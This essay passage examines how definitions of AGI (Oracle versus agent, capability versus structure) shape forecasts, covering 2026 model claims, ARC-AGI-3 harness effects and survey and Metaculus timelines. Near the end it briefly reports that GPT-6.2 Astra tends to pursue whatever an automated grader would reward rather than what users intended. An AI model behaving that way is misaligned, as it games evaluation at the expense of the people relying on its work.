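Some people go further and argue that general intelligence is a particular algorithm that humans use and machines might only approximate. In an online exchange about defining AGI by its internals, a defender of this view compared such machines to Taylor polynomials, simple formulas that closely match a more complicated function near one point. The formula x − x³/6 approximates the sine of x near zero. At x = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4792 and the true value is 0.4794, but at x = 3 the formula gives −1.5 and the true value is 0.14. Someone who tested only values near zero would think the two were nearly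 the same.

The defender expected approximations of AGI to need more computing power than real AGI, to be brilliant at some problems and hopeless at others, and to struggle in new fields without help. The distinction would affect forecasts that extrapolate from the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The defender thought these lengths should eventually grow faster than exponentially if the systems are acquiring the same general ability that humans have. If the systems are only approximations, the old trend might continue.

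The critic in the exchange doubted that there is a single correct algorithm, and imagined many methods with different mixes of strengths. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues similarly in Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, people have no general intelligence for machines to approximate.

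The critic preferred to define AGI by capability, counting software as AGI if it could cause human extinction despite people's efforts to stop it. Another participant objected that this would include a program that steers an asteroid into the Earth. That is a good objection to defining AGI by a single effect, but it doesn't apply to definitions that require ability in many subjects.

The defender's argument is a good reason to study a system's internals when making a forecast, but a weaker reason to include them in the definition, because an approximation might differ from the real thing only in circumstances that never arise. The defender imagined an approximation that stayed coherent for a thousand years and broke down much later, long after any forecasting question would need an answer.

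### Structure matters more than purpose

All of these arguments concern how a system works or learns, and none depends on what its makers wanted. Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced it. Chollet's formula has no term for the developer's intentions.

Suppose a company builds an Oracle only to answer questions and promises never to sell an agent. An engineer at a customer's office then connects the Oracle to a browser, an email account and a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Within hours, it is running the customer's battery project well.

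If the definition depends on what the makers built a system for, an Oracle AI will never be AGI, however many projects it runs. But if the definition depends on what the current user wants, the same system becomes AGI as soon as someone wants it to run projects, even without any scientific progress. Neither definition is much use for forecasting when machines will be able to run projects.

A definition based on structure handles this case better because it separates an Oracle that can form and revise plans from one that can output only a probability. But a capability test would reveal the same difference once the engineer had connected each Oracle, so the examiner doesn't need a separate condition on structure. Structural evidence is most valuable when the test is easy to game or the system will face situations that nobody can test in advance.

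The makers' purpose still matters for predicting when an Oracle will become an agent. A company that wants an agent will train it on long projects and sell it with the necessary tools. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure toward agents, because human feedback and supervision are slow and expensive. A forecaster should account for that pressure when estimating the date, but doesn't need to define AGI by anyone's intentions.

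The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses both purpose and capability to classify AI. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials, technical documentation and similar documents, which makes the purpose checkable. A system intended for screening job applicants generally counts as high-risk for that reason. If another company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties. But the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, however the provider markets it. The Act does not use either term to define AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI.

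### Counting what a system could do with extra work

The Oracle was only an afternoon's work away from running the battery project before the engineer arrived, so it seems odd to say that it lacked the ability then. A definition could instead count whatever a system could do after a stated amount of extra work. This is a middle position because it still depends on performance but also counts abilities that the system's structure makes easy to add.

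People already make allowances of this kind. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "Expert" because it drew better than most people. They thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Skilled users sold prompts to others. Chollet's framework also includes a system's "potential" on a task, meaning the skill it would reach after the best possible course of training.

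The problem is deciding how much work to allow. Compare the Oracle with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and with a computer that has no software at all:

| Extra work allowed | Oracle AI | AlphaGo | Computer with no software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers questions | Plays Go | Does nothing |
| One engineer for an afternoon | Runs most cognitive projects | Plays Go on a new website | Runs a simple program |
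| A large team for a year, including new training | Probably does more, and faster | May play other games | Runs whatever the team can build |
| Unlimited | AGI, if anyone can build it | AGI, if anyone can build it | AGI, if anyone can build it |

A definition that allows no extra work excludes an ability that the Oracle almost has, but one that allows unlimited work no longer distinguishes between the three machines, because the team could build an AGI and install it.

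Block makes a similar point, that an ability someone could have acquired isn't one they already have. Surgeons could conceivably have given former US president Jimmy Carter a womb, but the actual Carter still couldn't have a baby. Genewein and colleagues face the same problem when they compare superintelligence with groups of people, since a group with enough time could build a superintelligence and use it to do the task. They therefore limit the group to tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010.

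If a definition limits only the time allowed for turning an Oracle into an agent, an Oracle could become AGI without changing, because engineers' tools improve. Suppose that the conversion would take 16 weeks in 2030 and that this time halves every year. The same Oracle would become AGI in 2032 under a four-week limit and in 2034 under a one-week limit. Specifying the tools as well as the time would avoid this, as Genewein and colleagues do by specifying the technology of 2010.

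The kind of work matters too, since an engineer who writes special rules for each task supplies some of the ability. One test for this is to connect the same software to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, most of the ability comes from the software. This test won't settle every case, but it is more informative than counting the hours engineers spent.

### Whose tasks count

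Any capability definition also needs a list of tasks, or at least a rule for choosing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice always involves social and political values. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that people who call behaviour intelligent are both describing it and approving of it. People who disagree about which behaviour is desirable will therefore define intelligence differently, and more data won't resolve the disagreement.

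OpenAI's charter openly bases its definition on economically valuable work, which might exclude unpaid care for a relative. Morris and colleagues include things people value for other reasons, such as art, but leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this omission hard to explain, since physical tasks are no harder to test. Morris and colleagues observe that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. That is a reason to expect AGI later if the definition includes physical tasks, but it doesn't show that the definition should leave them out.

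Morris and colleagues present their levels as a common language for comparing systems and assessing risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for comparing systems may not be the best for assessing risks. Someone has to decide which risks matter most, and people who worry about extinction will choose different tests from people who worry about present harms. Someone also has to decide when to change the levels, and Aguilera Briones notes that the framework has no established procedure for this, which leaves revisions to discretion.

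Chollet largely agrees about values. His formula includes a value for each task, which he calls subjective. Two assessors using the same formula and the same results can rank two machines in opposite orders if one values nursing at zero and the other values it highly.

This criticism applies to design definitions as well, because someone has to decide which processes or purposes count as "intelligence". Forecasting is still possible, because once the tasks are fixed, an examiner can test whether a machine does them, even if many people would have chosen other tasks. But a headline that gives a date for "AGI" doesn't show which tasks the forecaster chose, and readers may assume they are the ones they care about themselves.

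*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that policymakers watch for particular dangerous capabilities instead of waiting for an unspecified AGI threshold. It lists sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes. An Oracle could reach expert level in virology just by answering questions, but fully autonomous research requires a system that can run its own experiments.

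## Are the models of 2026 oracles, agents or AGI?

An engineer would have had to spend an afternoon setting up the imaginary Oracle before it could run a battery project. The developers of the leading 2026 models have already done that work. They sell the same model to answer questions in a chat window and to operate a computer in a harness, so it can look like an Oracle to one customer and an agent to another.

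### One set of weights, two kinds of system

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Using the finished model normally leaves them unchanged. The model takes in text and produces more text, and what happens next depends on the program around it.

In a plain chat window, the program shows the text to the user and waits. A harness works differently:

1. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser.
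2. The model produces either a reply or a "tool call", a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it.
3. If the text is a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the record back to the model and returns to step 2, until the model produces a final reply.

This is the battery company's loop with a program in the employee's place. The weights are the same in both cases.

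OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises it both for answering questions and for carrying out tasks. The page reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and shows the model filling in a tax form and searching for a paediatrician. Customers can use Astra in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's Codex harness, or through an interface for building their own software. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, were connecting it to their own harness on launch day.

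OpenAI built Astra both to answer and to act, so we can't tell from OpenAI's purpose whether Astra is an Oracle. In a chat window with no tools, Astra clearly fits only one of the four meanings of "oracle", a system whose operators don't permit it to act. OpenAI did not build it only to answer, and its text can include commands. It is much harder to establish whether Astra has goals about the world.

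### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at a briefing about Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to control a computer.

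When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept about the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). He was less guarded in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts two earlier declarations. In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a definition his September post didn't mention. An Oracle connected only to a screen would fail that test, and nobody has shown that Astra would pass it.

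Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, but that doesn't make the claim false. Marcus's more serious complaint, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, was that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

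OpenAI's leaders didn't agree either. About a week before the briefing, Sam Altman told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. Huxiu counts three answers from three executives within ten days. It is hard to know what Chen's 80% measures without a shared definition.

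### Astra and the proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, so the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's published results with tests proposed by others. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), covers areas including conversation, employment, robotics, scientific discovery and learning new games.

The comparison has large gaps. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must originate something that its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. Claims of generality therefore rest on the abilities that people happened to measure, although a missing result isn't a failure.

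The society also included ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. They regarded success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. On launch day, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten.

Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair for the screenplay task, because very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. It is less fair for mastering a new video game within hours, which many teenagers can do.

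Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such failures rule out AGI only if the definition requires every human ability. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues require a system to perform most cognitive tasks, so a few of these failures wouldn't disqualify it.

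Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the public evidence doesn't establish that Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition. By the same reasoning, the evidence can't rule it out.

Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That alone is a weak objection, since AGI is supposed to match people, but he also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023, about three years before Huang, that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

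### How a harness changes a score

The most discussed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the foundation's tests of Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in the other harness, a "provider adapter" that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

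OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models reason privately before choosing an action. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

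OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used "compaction", which summarises a long record so that the model can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as much output text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The pattern has continued with newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | What the other harness provides |
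|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider adapter that retains reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | An agent loop with a command line and file tools |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's December results, which include the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. A forecaster who had predicted a score above 95% by the end of 2026 would therefore be right only if scores from other harnesses count.

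Comparing scores across the two columns is misleading. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The reasoning setting mattered far less once Astra could keep its thoughts between moves. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. Astra probably spent much of its effort in the standard harness working out the same game again before each move.

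Astra's higher score, with the adapter, is more informative for someone who wants to know what it can do at work, because customers can buy the adapter's features. People also play the games with their memories intact. But a common setup is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

Running a weaker model in the same harness helps to show whether the ability comes from the model or the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, so they can't explain Astra's near-perfect score without a better model. Software contributed a great deal to Claude Opus 5's score, which rose from less than half of Astra's standard score to 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness in the last row. But the harness's tools were general ones for running commands and searching files, so Opus still had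 to work out the games.

A system can learn a new game without changing its weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open-source model on a single graphics processor, without internet access or any training on the test games. The model tried a few actions at a time and wrote down the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. The best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Everything learned during play was kept in the model's input and files, as it would be for an Oracle run in a loop.

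Similarly, Astra invented a compact notation for the objects and controls in each game. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation acknowledges that it had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient. However, Huxiu points out that Astra discards each notation after use and doesn't build on it in later tasks. Doing so would require the kind of lasting memory for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

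ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and clear end points, unlike most of life. When the foundation launched them, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it's difficult to accuse it of changing its standard after the result.

### Proofs and practical work

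In 2026 AI systems also solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, with proofs that a computer could check step by step. In September the company announced that a stronger internal model had produced a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. This version includes an outside force. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

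A proof is the kind of answer people would want from an Oracle, because the question is precise, the answer is text, and it is correct whether or not anyone acts on it.

A finished proof doesn't show how the system found it. A system might spend days testing ideas, running programs and abandoning dead ends before it produces a page of mathematics. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs drew on the same abilities as its games: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. If so, the systems worked more like agents, even though their output looks like an Oracle's.

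The proofs also came from different systems, and one came from a mathematician working with a model. According to OpenAI, Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof but did not discover it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several have done, and nobody has built a system that combines the best results from each.

Comparing results for a single model avoids this problem. Sol could settle a famous conjecture but scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can play. That makes it look like an Oracle, much better at answering questions than at acting. The harness explains part of the gap, but even with its own reasoning retained, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

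Astra's results are more mixed. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can complete tasks on a computer. But even with tools, it scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, about the same as its 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests practical work. These percentages depend on how hard the test writers made the questions, so they can't show that answering is generally ahead of acting.

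Evidence about reliability is more useful. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every hour, the chance of success after *t* hours would be 0.5^(*t*/12), which falls to 80% after about 3.9 hours. The reported 70 minutes is less than a third of that. Errors accumulate over long projects, but Astra evidently also fails at some fairly short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length.

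Some of these failures may involve judgement that an exam doesn't test. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself, falling behind on the rent, approving staff leave indiscriminately and losing $62,000 in four months. A language model would probably say that a shop should pay its rent if someone asked, but running the shop also requires noticing that the rent is due without being asked.

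Human supervision can hide this weakness. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". A test that recorded only the final result would count this as a success.

None of this shows that the models lack goals or that their design prevents them from acting. A program can check a proof, but most office work, such as deciding whom to hire, can't be checked quickly. Marcus expected Astra to do best in fields where its answers can be verified. Developers can use automatic checks to reward correct answers during training. A system could therefore be much better at proofs than at running a shop even if its developers had wanted an agent from the start.

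The newest models have another weakness, which would be as serious in an Oracle as in an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward. A mathematician can avoid much of this by stating the problem exactly, but someone who asks for a cheaper battery may not think to specify fire safety.

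In a harness, GPT-6.2 Astra chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal, so it is an agent in the sense used here, though not a reliable one. Whether it is AGI depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would count it as AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation still sees a gap between AI and people, and plans to release a test of invention in early 2027. Under OpenAI's charter, it would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the computer-use scores and the supervised playlist transfer don't come close to showing that it does.

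## How much does the definition change the forecast?

Anyone whose definition of AGI includes GPT-6.2 Astra would say AGI already exists, while someone with a stricter definition may expect it to take decades. Surveys and forecasting websites give some idea of how many years the definition adds to a forecast, though other factors change forecasts just as much.

### Tasks and occupations

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. They assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

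| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks hardly moved, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would have delayed the second date so much and hardly changed the first, so the answers about occupations probably don't reflect a settled view.

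Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues didn't know why they weren't, but suggested several reasons. They had told only the respondents who forecast tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other respondents had first forecast particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and may have had those hard cases in mind. Some people may have thought of tasks as purely mental. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Adoption seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because researchers would then be expecting employers to keep hiring people for almost seventy years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

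Some respondents may also have read "task" as something narrow that one person specifies and hands to another, whereas an occupation includes noticing what needs doing. An Oracle in a loop could do every task in that sense, but only an agent could hold the occupation. If enough respondents read the words this way, part of the gap between 2047 and 2116 reflects the difference between an Oracle and an agent. This is only a guess, because the survey didn't establish what respondents meant by a task.

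### The form of the question

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. The survey asked half of the respondents how likely machines were to reach a milestone within a given number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, their median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years, or by 2063. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach a given level, and their median answer for 50% was 20 years, or 2043. Both halves were given the same definition, so the form of the question alone changed the median by 20 years. Sarma and colleagues estimated such effects at ten to fifteen years.

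Changing the definition had a larger effect. Among the half of respondents who gave a number of years, the median answer for full automation of labor was 70 years, 50 more than for high-level machine intelligence.

The headline dates also depend on how the analysts combined the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the probabilities for each year, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%. Hardly any gave a probability close to the average of about 50%, so 2116 is not a typical researcher's forecast.

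Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations and takes the median of the probabilities rather than the average, though he has very little confidence that the median is better here. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes sense if the two questions mean the same thing, but if respondents had different machines in mind, 2073 doesn't forecast the arrival of either. He also found that people report the date for tasks far more often than the later date for occupations, so many readers have probably seen only the date for tasks.

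An older survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), defined "high-level machine intelligence" less strictly, as machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For a 50% chance of such machines, respondents gave a median date of 2040 and a mean of 2081. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very distant dates raised the mean. The later survey, conducted in 2016, set a harder condition and gave 2061. The definition probably explains some of the 21-year difference between 2040 and 2061, but the respondents and the method of combining their answers also differed.

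The shared name leads to mistakes. Sarma and colleagues at one point use the older wording to describe the 2023 results, which would make 2047 the forecast for a much less capable machine.

In a small dataset of historical predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The 2023 survey's date for tasks fits this pattern, at 24 years ahead.

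### Newer surveys

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one of its kind in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, though AI Impacts has started a fourth. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of experts in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

The institute also asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

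Solving one of these problems is a far more precisely defined event than the arrival of AGI, and the experts still differed by 50 percentage points. This supports Sarma and colleagues' view that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI, though they don't say what percentage.

### Four definitions in one tournament

A more direct way to measure the effect is to have the same people forecast several definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results on AI it later presented with Rose Hadshar. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their figures over four months, until 31 October 2022. Only some of them answered each question. The table gives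 the median answers:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes a four-part checklist | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output in one year exceeds the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

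The checklist resembled the one in Barnett's Metaculus question on general AI, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The second event left the definition to Bostrom, so forecasters had to guess whether he would accept an Oracle as AGI. The last event defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the economy, which an AGI might not have.

For 2070, the superforecasters gave a probability above 50% under the checklist definition, 13% under the definition based on replacing labour and 3.8% under the one based on economic growth. The choice between superforecasters and experts mattered less, as the experts' probability was about twice as high for replacing labour and about four times as high for growth.

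The comparison isn't perfect, because the last two rows come from a survey run after the tournament. More people answered it, and they had no reward for accuracy and no team discussions. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while the survey was running. That should have made people expect AGI sooner, yet the events in those rows still got the lowest probabilities.

The tournament also shows how much the forecast depends on who makes it. On the day it closed, the Metaculus median for Barnett's question was 2040. The superforecasters' median for the tournament checklist was 2060, even though that checklist should be easier to pass because it omits the model car. The difference between the groups of forecasters outweighed the difference between the lists.

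### Oracles on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus have dealt with oracles directly, although only with superintelligent ones. In autumn 2024, forecasters answering Haifisch's question gave a median probability of 77% that an oracle superintelligence would come before a general one. The mean was lower, at 70.1%, because some forecasters gave much lower figures than the rest.

Two other Metaculus questions are about the wait after the first weak AGI. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 22.4 months until the first superintelligent oracle and 32.8 months until the first superintelligent AI. Metaculus has defined a superintelligent AI as one that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including cooking and professional sport. It may do so by designing robots or other systems. Snapshots of the oracle questions include the forecasts but not the resolution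 criteria, so it is unclear which of the four meanings of "oracle" forecasters used.

The next table compares these medians with those for Anthony's question on weak AGI and Barnett's on general AI. The waits for November 2024 come from Metaculus' pages on the oracle and on superintelligent AI. For March 2026, the general AI figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a stored copy of Barnett's question, and the weak AGI figure comes from another copy on Longterm Wiki. The last two rows use Metaculus figures from June and from later in the year. A dash means the snapshot has no figure.

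| Date of snapshot | Weak AGI | General AI | Wait from weak AGI to oracle | Wait from weak AGI to superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Early October 2027 | – | 19.7 months | 42.2 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 22.4 months | 32.8 months |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | – | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | – | 28.1 months |

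None of these questions had resolved by the last snapshot. In 2026, the choice between the two checklists changed the forecast by three to five years. Forecasters could move it almost as far by reacting to news or changing their minds, since the median date for general AI moved 27 months earlier between the last two rows.

The October 2025 figures seem to put the oracle near the end of August 2029 (22.4 months after 17 October 2027) and the superintelligent AI in July 2030 (32.8 months after the same date). The closest snapshot in time for general AI, from March 2026, puts it in September 2032, later than both.

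An oracle could arrive before general AI, because an oracle that only answers questions can't assemble a model car, as Barnett's list requires. But a superintelligent AI could do everything on that list, so it shouldn't arrive two years before the first system that can. The last snapshot has a smaller version of the same problem, since adding 28.1 months to 3 September 2027 puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before general AI.

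### Why medians do not simply add

Suppose a project has two stages. Each has a 60% chance of taking 1 year and a 40% chance of taking 20 years, and the length of one stage doesn't affect the other. The median for each stage is 1 year, so the medians add up to 2 years. But the chance that both stages are short is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The chance that exactly one is long, for a total of 21 years, is 48%, and the chance that both are long, for a total of 40 years, is 16%. The median for the whole project is therefore 21 years.

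Metaculus' forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from April 2026 to July 2031 for the arrival of weak AGI, and from 9.5 to 135 months for the wait between weak AGI and superintelligent AI.

A rough calculation can represent the forecast for weak AGI as four equally likely waits from the end of October 2025, of about 2, 12, 39 and 145 months, taken from a smooth curve through its quartiles. The same method gives about 4, 18, 64 and 366 months for the further wait until superintelligent AI. If the two waits are independent, there are 16 equally likely totals, of which eight are 76 months or less and eight are 103 months or more. This puts the median for superintelligent AI between early 2032 and the middle of 2034, and a finer version of the calculation puts it in 2033. That is after September 2032, so the forecast no longer contradicts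 the one for general AI.

The waits probably aren't independent, since anything that speeds up AI research would tend to shorten both. If they always rose and fell together, the medians would add exactly and the date would return to July 2030. But a long first wait could also make the second shorter. If weak AGI arrived late on Metaculus only because nobody had arranged the Turing test, a superintelligent AI could follow very quickly. The published medians don't show how strongly the waits are linked, so we can't conclude from them that the forecasters contradict themselves.

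### Different forecasters and different definitions

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* describes an earlier case. The median dates for weak AGI and general AI were then April 2026 and January 2031, about 57 months apart, yet the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligent AI was only 25.8 months. Besides the arithmetic of medians, commenters suggested that different people had answered each question and that some had forgotten to update their forecasts.

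In the last snapshot from 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast general AI, but only 357 had forecast the wait for superintelligent AI. People who expect superintelligence soon may be more inclined to answer a question about it. The oracle question had even fewer forecasters, with 231 in November 2024 and 240 in October 2025. Because that number barely grew, many of the forecasts could be old.

Definitions could also explain part of the mismatch. Some forecasters may count the months from a more impressive system than Anthony's checklist requires. If they count 28.1 months from general AI in November 2030, superintelligent AI arrives in March 2033, again after general AI. Barnett's question also requires a public announcement, while the superintelligence question only requires that someone create such a system. A company could build one and keep it secret, or never ask it to assemble a model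 car. That might explain a delay of months, but two years of secrecy seems a lot to assume.

The clearest sign that the word "oracle" causes trouble is that forecasters gave the oracle a longer tail than superintelligent AI. In October 2025, they put a quarter of the probability for the oracle beyond 159 months after weak AGI, compared with 135 months for superintelligent AI. If an oracle is any system that can answer every question better than people, a superintelligent AI would be one too, so the oracle could never come later. But if an oracle has to be a system that only answers questions, people might never build one once they had something more useful, which would explain the longer tail. The difference could also come from the two questions having different forecasters, so it is weak evidence about what any of them meant.

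Of these explanations, the arithmetic of medians has the most support, because it can explain the whole contradiction even if no forecaster made a mistake, but it doesn't rule out the others. Someone with access to the individual forecasts could check whether the people who answered all the questions were consistent.

### Whichever comes first

The opening case of the two forecasters suggests a simple model. Under a capability definition that accepts an Oracle, AGI arrives when either the Oracle or the agent does, whichever is first. Under an agent-only definition, it arrives when the agent does. In symbols:

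T(capability) = min(T(Oracle), T(agent))

T(agent-only) = T(agent)

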